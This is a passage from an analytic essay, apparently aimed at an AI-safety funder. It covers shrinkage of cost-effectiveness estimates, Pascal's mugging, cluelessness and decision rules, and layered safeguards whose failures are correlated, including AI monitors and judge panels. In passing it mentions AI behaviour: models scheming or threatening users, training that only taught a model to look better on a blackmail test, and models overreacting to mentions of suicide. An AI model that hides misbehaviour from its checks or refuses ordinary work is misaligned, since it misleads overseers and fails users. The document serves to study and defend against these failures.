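If her prior is right, she doesn't need another correction for the number of projects she looked at, because the shrinkage already allows for the curse. When titotal applied this shrinkage to the simulated charities, picking the highest adjusted estimate beat every other strategy.

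The funder estimated that the training method removes risk at $2 million per basis point. Her figure for an ordinary alignment grant is $54 million, assuming a baseline risk of 10% and a 5% reduction per doubling of the field, so her estimate makes the method 27 times as good as average. With a prior spread of 3 and an error of 10, that shrinks to 1.8 times as good, or about $29 million per basis point. With an error of only 3, it would be about $10 million. The method still looks better than the average grant, but by much less than her estimate implied.

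More evidence reduces the shrinkage. If four independent estimates of 75x each had an error of a factor of 10, their average would have an error of a factor of about 3.2, and the adjusted value would rise from 2.2x to 7.8x. Estimates from four people who had all read the team's proposal would not count as independent.

### Where the prior comes from

The result depends heavily on the prior. The beer site gives no reason for choosing ten imaginary reviews, and its rankings changed dramatically when it lowered the number. Choosing a prior for alignment projects is also hard to justify, because nobody has a list of projects with their true effects to base it on.

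People have argued about this since Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the case for shrinkage in *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). Dario Amodei worked out the mathematics for him. Karnofsky was arguing partly against people who claimed that charities reducing the risk of human extinction must be the best ones, because saving humanity is worth so much that any imaginable chance of success would be enough. He thought a rough estimate of an enormous benefit should hardly move a sensible prior.

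*Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* replies that the priors in his examples were extreme. Another critic pointed out that astronomers have already tracked about 90% of the asteroids big enough to have killed the dinosaurs, so there are known risks and known ways to spend money on reducing them. If humanity has a decent chance of a vast future, protecting it from such risks has enormous expected value. A prior that rules out such values therefore implies near-certainty that humanity has no such future.

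In the comments on that reply, Karnofsky agreed with its title. He said that the possibility of a vast gain neither disqualifies a charity nor shows that it's a good one.

A better choice of unit resolves some of the disagreement. One participant suggested putting the prior on the share of existential risk that a dollar removes, instead of on the number of lives it saves. The size of the future then no longer affects the comparison between projects, because it multiplies the value of each one equally. The remaining question, how much alignment projects differ in basis points of risk removed per dollar, is much more ordinary. The funder's prior already has this form.

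Its spread is still a guess. A commenter on Sempere's first experiment cited an essay arguing that charities within one field probably differ by less than a factor of about five, which fits a spread of 3 reasonably well. The researchers in the experiment would have chosen a far wider spread, but they were comparing items as different as a forum comment and the foundations of information theory, which a funder rarely has to do.

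Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019), by a former GiveWell analyst, rejects the whole procedure. It argues that ignorance isn't a probability distribution, and that a formula that needs a prior nobody has makes made-up numbers look rigorous. The essay recommends looking for projects that do well under several different models, and favouring those whose results people can observe. titotal likes the correction in theory but warns that in practice it adds new guesses and could make things worse.

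Both concerns are fair, but taking the 75x estimate at face value also assumes a prior, under which a project is as likely to be a million times better than average as twice as good. That prior is harder to defend than one with a spread of 3 or 10. The funder can run the calculation with both spreads, check whether the ranking changes, and distrust any conclusion that holds only with the spread of 10.

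GiveWell used a compromise when it estimated the value of treating children for parasitic worms. Its case relied mostly on follow-ups to a single study with suspiciously large effects, so it multiplied the benefit by 0.13. That multiplier is a judgement about one body of evidence, and critics can give specific reasons for changing it.

### When the probability is tiny

Shrinkage works well when estimates are off by a factor of 10 or 100, but it's less clear what to do about a one-in-a-trillion chance of an astronomical benefit.

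The standard example is Pascal's mugging. A stranger with no weapon asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises him a magical reward tomorrow. Pascal doesn't believe him, so the stranger raises the reward until its value multiplied by Pascal's tiny credence exceeds the value of the wallet. If Pascal maximises expected value and his credence falls more slowly than the promised reward grows, he has to hand over the wallet. Balfour (2020), in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, gives the mugger a new argument based on research into existential risk and humanity's long-term potential.

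Philosophers call a theory fanatical if it prefers a minuscule chance of a big enough prize to any certain good. Most people find this absurd, but it's hard to avoid. Suppose you can save 1,000 lives for certain. You would probably swap this for a 99% chance of saving a million. You might then give up another 1% of your remaining chance in order to multiply the lives by 1,000 again. Each swap looks like a good one, but after about 2,300 of them you have a one-in-ten-billion chance of saving an unimaginable number of people. If you reject that final gamble, you have to say which swap was a mistake, or accept that a series of improvements can leave you worse off.

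Ignoring every chance below a cutoff, such as one in a billion, is unreliable because whether a chance falls below the cutoff depends on how you describe it. If an engine can fail in 10,000 ways, each with a probability of one in ten billion, someone who ignored each of them would ignore a one-in-a-million risk of engine failure.

There are better reasons to distrust tiny probabilities. Nobody can tell by introspection whether their credence is 10⁻¹⁵ or 10⁻²⁵, yet the difference changes the expected value by a factor of ten billion. Any story in which paying Pascal's mugger saves a trillion people can also be matched by one in which paying kills them. And a person who acts on such numbers will end up obeying whoever invents the largest one.

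These are mainly reasons to distrust estimates with nothing behind them, which is also how Karnofsky deals with the mugger. His prior for the value of an action has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The mugger claims a value of X, with an error that is also about X, and the adjusted value is

X / (X² + 1)

This is about 0.1 for X = 10 and about 0.001 for X = 1,000, so larger promises from the mugger are worth less.

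This solution assumes that the error grows as fast as the claim and that the prior is bell-shaped, which makes extreme values very rare. In a comment on GiveWell's post, the philosopher Toby Ord agreed that people should adjust their estimates but thought neither a normal nor a lognormal prior was right for Pascal's mugging. If extreme values are less rare than a bell curve implies, a big claim can keep more of its value after the adjustment.

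Averaging several models doesn't solve the problem either. If 99 models value a project at 1x and one values it at 1,000,000x, the average is about 10,000x. A commenter on *The best cause will disappoint you* made this point against the idea that consulting many perspectives limits the influence of extreme ones. It does if each perspective gets a vote on what to do, but not if they are all combined into a single expected value.

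### Is AI safety a Pascal's mugging?

People often say that AI safety work is a Pascal's mugging, and others reply that it can't be, because an AI catastrophe isn't a remote possibility. Thornley (2026), in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, argues that this reply relies on the wrong probability.

In Thornley's story, God will toss a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven or hell. A stranger in an alley offers to rig the toss in your favor in exchange for your wallet. The 50% chance of hell is no reason to pay, because the chance that the stranger can change the result is minuscule. So a high baseline risk doesn't justify a grant unless the grant has a reasonable chance of lowering it.

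Thornley thinks AI safety passes this test, since most people are about four acquaintances away from the presidents and chief executives who matter. This argument is weak because billions of others are just as close. The funder's own numbers are more helpful. Even after shrinkage, her $10 million removes about a third of a basis point of risk, a 1 in 29,000 chance of averting a catastrophe.

People act on much smaller chances than that. Lewis (2023), in *Most*, small probabilities aren’t pascalian*, estimates that engine failure causes a fatal crash on fewer than one flight in a million, and pilots still rehearse for it. By Neyman's October estimate, one extra vote for Bores had about a 1 in 60,000 chance of getting him elected. People don't usually regard rehearsing for engine failure or voting as giving in to Pascal's mugging.

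The answer seems to change, though, if the same grant comes from 100,000 people who give $100 each. Each donor's chance of averting a catastrophe is then about one in three billion. If they all refuse to act on such a small chance, the project gets nothing, even though together they would have achieved the same as the funder does alone. A commenter on Thornley's post argued similarly that a rule is bad if following it means each person refuses to contribute when many small contributions would add up to a substantial reduction in risk. Another said that the debate is usually about what society or the US government should do, and that a government's chance of making a difference isn't tiny.

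But small chances don't always add up. If a million people give the stranger in the alley their wallets, God's coin is no more likely to land heads than if one person does, because all their chances depend on whether that one man has magical powers. Similarly, if everyone in a research programme relies on the same idea, and that idea has a one-in-a-billion chance of being right, hiring more people won't raise the programme's chance of success above one in a billion.

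The funder should therefore ask how much risk a whole line of work could remove if it had all the money and people it could use. Sempere's most pessimistic estimate of the risk reduction the AI safety community has achieved so far is 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000. If that is roughly right, a $100 donation to typical work in the field funds a small share of an effort with a real chance of making a difference. The estimate doesn't apply to a project that relies on an idea nobody else in the field shares, so such a project needs its own evidence that the idea might work.

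## Deciding when an intervention might do harm

The funder now expects the training method to remove about a third of a basis point of risk for her $10 million. She got this estimate by multiplying probabilities and shrinking the result towards an average, and neither step can produce a number below zero. In her first calculation she gave the method a 5% chance of backfiring, or raising the risk it should lower, but she has ignored that chance since.

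### How alignment work can backfire

Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, thinks almost anything people do in AI could have unintended bad effects. In an October 2025 podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he gives the example of research that detects whether an AI is scheming and trains it not to. The research might excite people so much that they drop a different approach that would have worked. It might also give them a false sense of security, so that they move on to other problems too early.

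Even a method that works can help the wrong people. Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, pointed out that a group trying to seize power would want AIs that reliably follow its orders, and Karnofsky agreed. Wiblin also argued that protecting AI models from sabotage might do harm, because the US and China may be less eager to race if each fears that the other has tampered with its models. Karnofsky answered that they might race anyway, because each would expect the other to take the risk.

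A safety measure can also backfire by making a model worse at its job, which can drive users to a model without it. Someone who uses language models in healthcare described an example in a comment on *Why Even Experts Don’t Know What to Do About AI Risk*, a 2026 post co-written by Luc Brinkman. They said newer models overreact so badly when a patient mentions suicide that the commenter's application still runs on old ones. One complaint doesn't show how common the problem is.

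Alignment work might also speed up AI development or hide failures that would have made people more careful. Both worries come up in the argument over RLHF.

### Was RLHF research a mistake?

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give the kind of answer they prefer. Safety researchers, including Christiano, developed it to teach AI what people want when nobody can write that down as a formula. OpenAI then used it to build ChatGPT, whose success set off a rush of investment.

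Critics say that RLHF turned a clumsy text predictor into an assistant people would pay for, which brought in money and competitors and left less time to solve alignment. They also say it trains away the behaviour people notice and dislike, such as openly threatening users, so a model with the same underlying problems no longer alarms them.

Christiano defended RLHF research in 2023. He argued that RLHF hadn't mattered much to profits, because training models to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and that companies would soon have adopted RLHF anyway. He also thought researchers needed a basic method before they could work productively on harder problems, such as supervising a model whose answers people can't judge.

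The argument that companies would have adopted RLHF anyway applies to its benefits as well as its harms. If someone else would soon have developed it, the safety researchers did less harm by developing it first, but they also did less good.

Suppose, as the funder did earlier, that an extra year before dangerous AI would lower the risk by 5 percentage points. Suppose also that RLHF improved later alignment work, which lowered the risk by 1 point. With these invented numbers, the research was harmful if it brought dangerous AI forward by more than a fifth of a year, or about ten weeks. Nobody can measure the speed-up that precisely, so well-informed people who agree about almost everything else can still disagree about whether the research helped.

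The problem with the warning-sign argument is that it would count against all safety work. An interpretability tool that lets developers find and fix a deceptive model also removes a warning, and so does an ordinary bug fix. Following the argument consistently would mean leaving AI dangerous enough to frighten people and hoping that the first accident is small.

A narrower version of the argument still holds, because some techniques remove a problem's symptoms but not its cause. Training on near-copies of the blackmail test had roughly this effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The funder can ask the training team how they would know if their method had only taught the model to look better. A good answer would include tests they never use in training and an untreated copy of the model for comparison.

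### What doubt about the sign does to value

Suppose that if a project has any effect, it does either a certain amount of good, G, or the same amount of harm. If it helps with probability p, its expected value is

pG − (1 − p)G = (2p − 1)G

A project with a 60% chance of helping and a 40% chance of doing equal harm keeps 20% of its full value. If the chances are 51% and 49%, it keeps 2%. The funder's adjusted price for the training method, $29 million per basis point, didn't allow for harm. The table shows how that price rises as harm becomes more likely.

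| Chance of helping, if it has an effect | Value kept | Price per basis point | Harm that would cancel the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | $36 million | 9 times as large |
| 60% | 20% | $145 million | 1.5 times as large |
| 51% | 2% | $1.45 billion | 1.04 times as large |

In the last column, the possible harm and the possible good can differ in size. A project with a 60% chance of helping and a 40% chance of doing harm has an expected value of zero if the harm would be one and a half times as large as the good.

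These prices can change what she should fund. If the catastrophe would kill a billion people, spending about $450 million on malaria nets could save as many lives as lowering the risk by a basis point. The training method is therefore a better buy than nets if its odds are 60/40, but a worse one if they are 51/49. The odds affect her choice among the three alignment teams only if one team is more likely to do harm than another. A project with 60/40 odds is worth ten times as much as an otherwise identical one with 51/49 odds.

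### Karnofsky's odds

Wiblin asked whether someone on a well-defined safety project could be 60% confident of doing good, or whether it was "more like a sort of 51/49 situation". Karnofsky answered, "I tend to think it's worse than 51/49."

*Why Even Experts Don't Know What to Do About AI Risk* restates this as a 49% chance that his actions are making things worse. That is roughly what he said, but it leaves out that he was talking about people who want to improve the future of humanity over billions of years. He agreed with Wiblin that 60/40 is more reasonable for someone with narrower aims. He still put the odds of helping slightly above even and called AI safety a great cause to work in, though he thinks doubt about whether the work helps or harms makes AI's advantage over other causes smaller than many of his colleagues believe.

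Some of his reasons matter only in the very long term. For example, AIs might run the universe better than people would, in which case controlling them would be a mistake. A funder who wants to prevent a billion deaths in the next few decades can ignore that possibility, but not the risk that an intervention will give false assurance or speed up the AI race.

Wiblin found it hard to believe that doubling all the safety work in the world would have only a 51% chance of helping. Karnofsky agreed that the chance would probably be higher, because the luck of individual projects averages out. If each project independently had a 51% chance of doing one unit of good and a 49% chance of doing one unit of harm, a thousand projects would have a 73% chance of doing more good than harm overall, and ten thousand would have a 98% chance. But each project would still do only 0.02 units of net good on average,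 so funding more of them would make the funder more confident of helping without increasing the good she can expect per dollar. That confidence would be unjustified if all the projects relied on the same mistaken idea.

### When no odds seem justified

Odds of 51/49 are at least odds. Some philosophers think that questions like this don't justify any particular number.

In 2016 Hilary Greaves distinguished two ways of being clueless about consequences. If someone leaves home a minute later, the delay will change who meets whom and eventually which people are born, but there's no reason to expect the change to be good or bad. This is simple cluelessness, and people can reasonably ignore it. In complex cluelessness, there are specific reasons to expect good effects and specific reasons to expect bad ones, with no clear way to weigh them. Saving children from malaria might increase the population,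 or reduce it if parents respond by having fewer children. A larger population might speed up invention or damage the environment. Alignment research raises a similar problem because it might make AI safer but also speed up its development.

Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, represents this kind of ignorance with imprecise probability. A person has a set of probability functions, each compatible with the evidence, instead of one probability for each outcome. An option then has a range of expected values. Mogensen considers the maximality rule, under which an option is permissible unless some other option has a higher expected value on every function in the set.

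Mogensen applies the maximality rule to two charities, one that distributes malaria nets and one that grants wishes to seriously ill children. Almost everyone who compares charities prefers the nets. But the nets' effects over the next few thousand years could easily outweigh the lives they save now, and those effects will be bad in expectation under at least one reasonable probability function. So under the rule, someone who cares only about doing the most good may give to either. Mogensen expects work on the far future, including AI risk, to have the same problem, because nobody has good evidence that it achieves its aims.

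He admits that he can't prove the set of reasonable functions is that wide, and he is inclined to think the usual rankings of charities are right. But he can't find a decision theory that supports those rankings without understating how little anyone knows.

### Four rules, one choice

Suppose the funder can fund either project A, perhaps an ambitious training method, or project B, perhaps a set of repairs to monitoring software. The lowest and highest expected values she considers reasonable are −2 and +5 basis points of risk removed for A, and +0.1 and +0.2 for B. These numbers are invented.

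| Rule | What it compares | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Maximality | Whether one project is better on every reasonable estimate | Either |
| Maximin | The lowest estimates, −2 and +0.1 | B |
| Minimax regret | The most she could lose by choosing wrongly, 2.2 for A and 4.9 for B | A |
| Averaging | The midpoints, +1.5 and +0.15 | A |

The maximality rule doesn't help her choose between A and B. It rules out leaving the money in the bank, because B is better than nothing on every estimate, but it permits A, which may be worse than nothing. Even if new evidence raised both ends of A's range by 0.1, she could still choose either.

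Maximin is too cautious. Under maximin, we would choose B even if A's range went from −0.01 to +1,000. Mogensen objects that rationality may allow such pessimism but surely doesn't require it.

Adding a third project can change which of the first two minimax regret favors. Suppose project C would be worth +6 if A is worth −2 and B +0.1, but −10 if A is worth +5 and B +0.2. The largest possible regret is then 8 for A, 5.9 for B and 15 for C, so the rule switches from A to B, even though she has learned nothing new about either.

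Averaging gives a definite answer, but she has to choose a weight for each estimate, and using the midpoint assumes both ends are equally plausible. If she considers only the two ends, she should choose A unless she puts at least 70% of the weight on the bad one. Whether the bad end deserves that much weight is much easier to argue about than the whole range. Defenders of imprecise probabilities will reply that if she could justify a weight, she wouldn't have needed the range.

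Mogensen also uses an example from the philosopher Adam Elga to show how the maximality rule lets people pass up a sure gain. Suppose someone has no idea how likely an event is. One bet pays $15 if the event doesn't happen and loses $10 if it does, and a second bet does the reverse. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5. But each bet looks bad on some reasonable probability, so the rule lets the person turn down the first and then the second. The same could happen with grants. One project might do harm if alignment is easy and another if it's hard, while the pair does good either way. A funder should therefore consider such projects together before rejecting either.

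### The argument from unawareness

The funder at least knew what A might do. *Cluelessness* (DiGiovanni, 2026) summarises a more radical argument, which DiGiovanni had set out at length in a series of posts. It starts from unawareness, meaning that people picture many outcomes only vaguely and have never thought of others. The argument has three premises.

1. To prefer one action to another for the sake of everyone it affects, a person needs grounds to expect better total consequences from it. It isn't enough that the action fits a sensible rule of thumb.
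2. If the person's understanding of the consequences is too vague, there are no such grounds. Any exact expected value would be arbitrary, and the person shouldn't force a best guess either.
3. Everyone's understanding of total consequences, across the whole future and everywhere in the universe, is in fact that vague.

It follows that nobody has an impartial reason to prefer any action to any other. The conclusion covers AI safety along with everything else.

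The third premise depends partly on history. People who try to improve the distant future keep discovering considerations that make a plan that seemed good look bad, so there are probably more to come. DiGiovanni also thinks they don't know how good or bad a future run by AI would be compared with the alternatives, or whether a given project makes that future more or less likely. When he models work on an AI safety intervention, the result is positive on some reasonable estimates and negative on others.

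DiGiovanni argues that we can't assume the unknown effects are as likely to be good as bad and so cancel out, because not knowing whether they are good or bad overall is different from knowing that they balance. If someone discovers a new way for alignment work to backfire, that should also change their view of what else they may have missed, so they can no longer assume that the remaining unknown effects balance.

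He doesn't conclude that nothing matters. Honesty and compassion can still guide people who are clueless about total consequences.

### Best guesses and fragile beliefs

Lewis argues in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility* that people should make their best guess and act on it. His evidence comes from his own forecasts. In December 2017 he gave a 10% chance that another EU country would schedule a referendum on leaving the EU or the euro before 2019, though he knew almost nothing about the politics of the 27 countries involved. No country scheduled one, and he scored 0.02 on a scale where lower is better and a guess of 50% scores 0.5. He averaged about 0.23 over all his forecasts, compared with about 0.32 for the median forecaster on the same questions. He reasons that if quick guesses about unfamiliar politics are better than chance, quick guesses about the long-term future probably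 are too.

He also argues that imprecise probabilities make learning too hard. If someone's set initially includes every possible bias of a coin, then even after they watch it land heads a thousand times, their probability of heads on the next toss will still range from 0 to 1. And under the maximality rule, one pessimistic function can block a project that looks good on all the others, even if the person finds that function much less plausible than the rest.

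The veto is a serious problem for the rule. The forecasting evidence is weaker, because forecasters find out within a year or two whether they were right, while nobody has been able to check a guess about the next million years. DiGiovanni doesn't deny that the forecasting record counts for something, but he says it's unclear how to weigh it against the ways people's hunches might mislead them on such a different question. The funder's question is somewhere between short-term forecasting and guessing about the next million years. She wants to know what happens in the next few decades, but she will never see what would have happened without the grant.

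Lewis agrees with Greaves and Mogensen that the problem is real, but he describes it as fragile belief. A person might put both the chance that a coin lands heads and the chance that economic growth helps the distant future at 50%. An hour's thought won't change the first estimate, but it could easily change the second. Simple cluelessness is like the coin, so further thought won't help. Complex cluelessness is a sign that more thought is worthwhile, and Lewis believes that effective altruists have spent too much time refining the easier numbers.

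This is good advice for the funder. Spending a month finding out whether the training method's test result is 90% or 93% would hardly change her estimate of the method's value. If she spent that month on whether the method would speed up development, and her odds moved from 51/49 to 60/40, her estimate would rise tenfold. If they moved to 49/51, she would know not to fund it.

A 2026 competition on the EA Forum, a website for effective altruists, drew further replies to DiGiovanni. One entry argued that unawareness is a problem for every decision. Nobody can list every way a sandwich might hurt them, yet people still eat sandwiches. DiGiovanni answers that people understand sandwiches well and have eaten thousands of them safely, so their verdict doesn't depend on arbitrary guesses about what they've missed. The entry replied that no two situations are exactly alike, and that predictability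 falls gradually from dice to elections to the far future, with no point at which guesses become worthless.

Another entry accepted most of the argument but asked how far it extended. It imagined a train that stops at increasingly realistic choices. At the first stop, the passenger has to decide whether to press a button that would certainly wipe out humanity, and nearly everyone knows what to do. At a later stop, the passenger can prevent a superintelligent AI from attempting the same thing. The right choice there is slightly less clear, because survivors of a failed attempt might be more careful afterwards. Further along, the passenger is lobbying the US government to take nuclear risks more seriously, which could make things worse in many ways. The author didn't claim to know whether any real choice comes before the point where we no longer have reason to prefer one option over another.

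Together, these entries narrow the claim DiGiovanni has to defend. Total consequences can clearly guide some imaginable choices, so he has to show that real choices are too far removed from those for total consequences to guide them. I expect most readers to find this at least plausible for effects over billions of years. It is much less convincing for a project meant to stop an AI from killing people in 2035.

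### Leaving out the effects nobody can weigh

Common sense suggests instead that we ignore whatever can't be weighed and decide on the rest. *Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) turned this into a formal theory. Its authors include DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton. Clifton stepped down as head of the Center on Long-Term Risk in 2025 over doubts similar to Karnofsky's, according to *Why Even Experts Don’t Know What to Do About AI Risk*.

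One example uses Mogensen's two charities, one that provides bed nets and one that grants wishes to ill children. The nets are worth 10 to a child who would have died, and the wish is worth 1 to a child who is ill. Future generations get −100 if the world's resources run out and +50 if they don't. With the wish, the chance of running out is 30%, so the total expected value is 6. With the nets, the chance could be anything from 30% to 80%, so the total is between −60 and +15. Because that range includes values above and below 6, the maximality rule permits either charity. Bracketing sets future generations aside, because it's unclear which charity is better for them, and favors the nets because 10 is more than 1.

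Bracketing has two versions. Bottom-up bracketing leaves out each person for whom the comparison is unclear. This can go badly wrong, because the comparison may be unclear for each of two people but clear for the pair, as when one of them is sure to win a large prize but nobody knows which. Kollin and colleagues therefore prefer top-down bracketing, which looks for the largest groups of people for whom the comparison is clear and follows the result if it is the same for every such group.

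Both versions can rank options in a circle. In this example from the paper, nobody has any idea how likely the event is.

| Option | Value to person 1 | Value to person 2 if the event happens | Value to person 2 if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Y | 1 | 20 | 2 |
| Z | 0 | 10 | 20 |

It's unclear whether X or Y is better for person 2, so the choice depends on which is better for person 1, and X beats Y. Y beats Z for the same reason. But whatever happens, person 2 would gain more from having Z instead of X than person 1 would lose, so Z beats X.

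Someone with circular rankings may accept a series of trades that leaves them with a slightly worse version of what they started with. Kollin and colleagues avoid this by first ruling out any plan that is clearly worse on ordinary expected value, then bracketing among the remaining plans. But people must then sometimes choose against bracketing's own ranking of two options. DiGiovanni also worries that the way people divide effects into those they can weigh and those they can't seems arbitrary.

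Bracketing also favours near-term work, since people usually have to leave out the distant future. Kollin and colleagues present this as a challenge to the view that effects on the far future matter most. Bracketing needn't count against AI safety, because an AI catastrophe would kill people who are alive now. But the funder can't use it to justify project A. Her range of −2 to +5 is already about the risk to those people, so if she leaves out everyone for whom the sign is unclear, she may have nobody left to consider.

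### What the funder can still do

The views disagree about what justifies a grant, but each leaves her something to do.

| View | What it recommends |
|---|---|
| Best guess | Subtract the expected harm and fund whatever has the highest value |
| Fragile belief | Think longer about the sign wherever more thought could change it, then act |
| Maximality | Reject any project that another beats on every estimate, and choose freely among the rest |
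| Maximin | Fund the project with the best worst case |
| Bracketing | Decide on the effects she can weigh, which will mostly be near-term |
| Unawareness | Look to honesty, compassion and other values that don't depend on total consequences |

Narrower goals help on most of these views. Nobody can say with confidence whether an intervention will make the next billion years go better or worse. If the goal is instead to make it less likely that an AI kills a billion people in the next 30 years, the funder can set aside doubts about whether human control is good in the very long run. She still faces more ordinary doubts about speed, misuse and false assurance, but she can investigate those. However, if her real reason for funding the work is its effect on the distant future, writing a narrower goal on the grant form leaves her just as clueless about that effect.

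Reversible steps can help limit harm. A funder can pay a team in stages to develop a training method, and stop if the method turns out to be more useful for building products than for safety. The team can delay publishing results that would help others build more capable models, and developers who adopt the method can keep their existing monitors running.

Keeping options open can also do harm. Karnofsky warns that giving a government the power to choose later is a gamble on who will be in office and what they will want. DiGiovanni thinks his argument probably applies even to saving the money for a better-informed future, because nobody can weigh all the effects of waiting either.

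Still, if the funder trusts her ranges at all, it is worth giving up some of A's benefit to limit its harm. Suppose paying in stages and holding back the riskiest results raises A's lowest estimate from −2 to +0.3 and lowers its highest from +5 to +4. A is then better than B on every estimate, and the funder would choose it under all four rules.

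## Adding up several imperfect safeguards

So far the funder has valued each project on its own. But developers already train their models to behave well, monitor them and restrict what they can access. They would add whatever she funds to these safeguards. A new safeguard makes a difference only when the existing ones would all have failed.

Layering safeguards like this is called defence in depth, an approach OpenAI borrows from aerospace and nuclear power. A nuclear plant, for example, has reliable equipment for normal operation, instruments that warn of trouble, and emergency plans in case those aren't enough. In *Human error* (2000), the psychologist James Reason presents such safeguards as slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes where the safeguard doesn't work, and an accident happens only when the holes in every slice line up. According to *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and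 Le Coze, 2020), Reason developed this model over about ten years with help from the engineer John Wreathall.

### Independent and shared failures

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2026) gives two extreme cases with ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together with probability 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If the same conditions defeat all ten, they fail together 10% of the time, so ten safeguards protect no better than one.

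Suppose instead that a developer has three safeguards. Each fails 10% of the time, and a shared condition with a probability of 5% defeats all three. (Perhaps the model has become too capable for its supervisors to follow what it is doing.) The rest of each safeguard's failures are independent. In the 95% of cases without the shared condition, each safeguard fails with probability

q = (0.10 − 0.05) / 0.95 = 5.3%

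so the probability that all three fail is

0.05 + 0.95 × q³ = 5.01%

Someone who just multiplied the three failure rates would get 0.1%, which is fifty times too low.

The developer can now add a fourth safeguard. It could be another of the same kind, or a much cruder one that fails 40% of the time but whose failures are independent of the shared condition and the other safeguards.

| Fourth safeguard | Chance that all fail, if the first three share a weakness | Chance that all fail, if they don't |
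|---|---|---|
| None | 5.01% | 0.10% |
| Same kind, fails 10% of the time | 5.00% | 0.01% |
| Unrelated, fails 40% of the time | 2.01% | 0.04% |

If the first three share a weakness, the crude safeguard removes 3 percentage points of risk and the reliable one removes about 0.01. If they don't, the reliable one is the better choice. So the funder can't rank two safeguards until she knows which ones are already in place. In general, a new safeguard removes

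P(all the existing ones fail) × P(the new one works when they have failed)

In the example with the shared weakness, the second factor is 60% for the crude safeguard and about 0.3% for the reliable one.

This means her estimate for the training method may be too high. She assumed that the method addresses half of the baseline risk, which gave an expected reduction of 22 basis points. But the baseline is the risk that remains after developers have used all the safeguards they already have. If the new method mostly prevents failures that existing training already prevents, it might address only a tenth of the remaining risk, and the expected reduction would fall to about 4 basis points.

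Testing each safeguard separately wouldn't reveal a shared weakness, because each fails 10% of the time either way. Testing them together might, because in 1,000 trials all three should fail about once if they are independent and about 50 times if they share the 5% condition. However, the shared condition has to come up in the tests as often as in real use, and testers may not be able to create it at all.

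Removing the shared condition can be as useful as adding a safeguard. If research halved the condition's probability from 5% to 2.5%, the joint risk would also roughly halve, even if the safeguards worked no better the rest of the time.

### Programs with the same mistakes

In the 1980s, some engineers hoped to make software more reliable by having separate teams write versions of the same program, running them all and accepting the majority's answer. This works well if people who work separately make different mistakes. Knight and Leveson tested whether they do in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile, and told them not to discuss it with each other. Each program had to pass 200 tests. In 1984 the researchers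 ran all 27 programs on the same million random cases and compared their answers with a trusted reference program's.

Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right in more than 99.9% of cases. If their failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same case about 126 times, given their individual failure rates. This happened 1,255 times, including two cases in which eight programs failed together.

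The students hadn't copied each other, and the shared failures involved programs from both universities. Four students had compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in theory but not when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be hard for everyone, and that ordinary testing may catch the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones. Reason similarly argues that accidents tend to recur in the same circumstances whoever is involved.

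Knight and Leveson concluded only that combining several versions may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it is useless. Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026). Two or more programs failed together in 429 cases, compared with an expected 115. But voting still helped, since a single program failed in 387 of the million cases on average, while a majority vote of three failed in 131.

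Much of that improvement came from outvoting one very bad program, which accounted for more than half of all failures. Voting helped less when the programs shared a mistake. In nearly a third of all possible trios, some wrong answers survived the vote, mostly because of one common error about circles.

Using different AI models helps, but their failures still overlap. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) gave 224 programming problems to twelve models. Taking a majority vote of five programs from different models raised the share of fully correct solutions from 88% to 91%, which is 44% of the gain expected if failures were independent. When all the programs came from one model, the figure was below 30%. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the wording of the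 request.

(A vote of three goes wrong if two members fail, whereas layered safeguards let an accident through only if all of them fail. These experiments are therefore evidence that failures overlap, but the sizes don't carry over directly.)

### Panels of AI judges

Developers also use AI models to check the work of other models, so it matters whether the checkers make the same mistakes. A standard formula converts a panel of k judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

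k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation, ρ, of 0.39 between the errors of two judges on a panel of nine AI judges, which made the panel worth only 2.18 independent votes. As the panel grows, its value approaches 1/ρ, or about 2.6 votes, so adding a thousand similar judges would add less than half a vote. All nine judges were wrong on the same 5.1% of items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item in the whole set.

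*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a lower correlation among ten judges, which together provided as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones. Varying the model family or the style of the instructions didn't eliminate the shared errors. More accurate models may not solve this either, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that their errors are more correlated.

These judges were doing ordinary tasks such as choosing the better of two chatbot answers, and nobody knows whether monitors that look for sabotage make the same mistakes as often. But a developer who runs five monitors from similar models shouldn't multiply their failure rates to estimate how often all five fail. If the funder's interpretability team can build a monitor that examines a model's internal activity instead of reading its answers, she should accept a higher failure rate from it than from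 a sixth monitor like the first five.

### How nuclear engineers estimate shared failures

Nuclear engineers have studied this problem for decades. The IAEA, the international nuclear agency, defines common-cause failures as multiple component failures that result from shared root causes. In the simplest model, which the software company PTC describes in *Beta Factor Model*, a single cause disables every component in a group at once, as the 5% condition does to all three safeguards in the earlier example.

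American regulators use a more detailed version, which Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model*. Engineers count how many failure events disabled exactly k components in a group, and divide by the total number of failure events:

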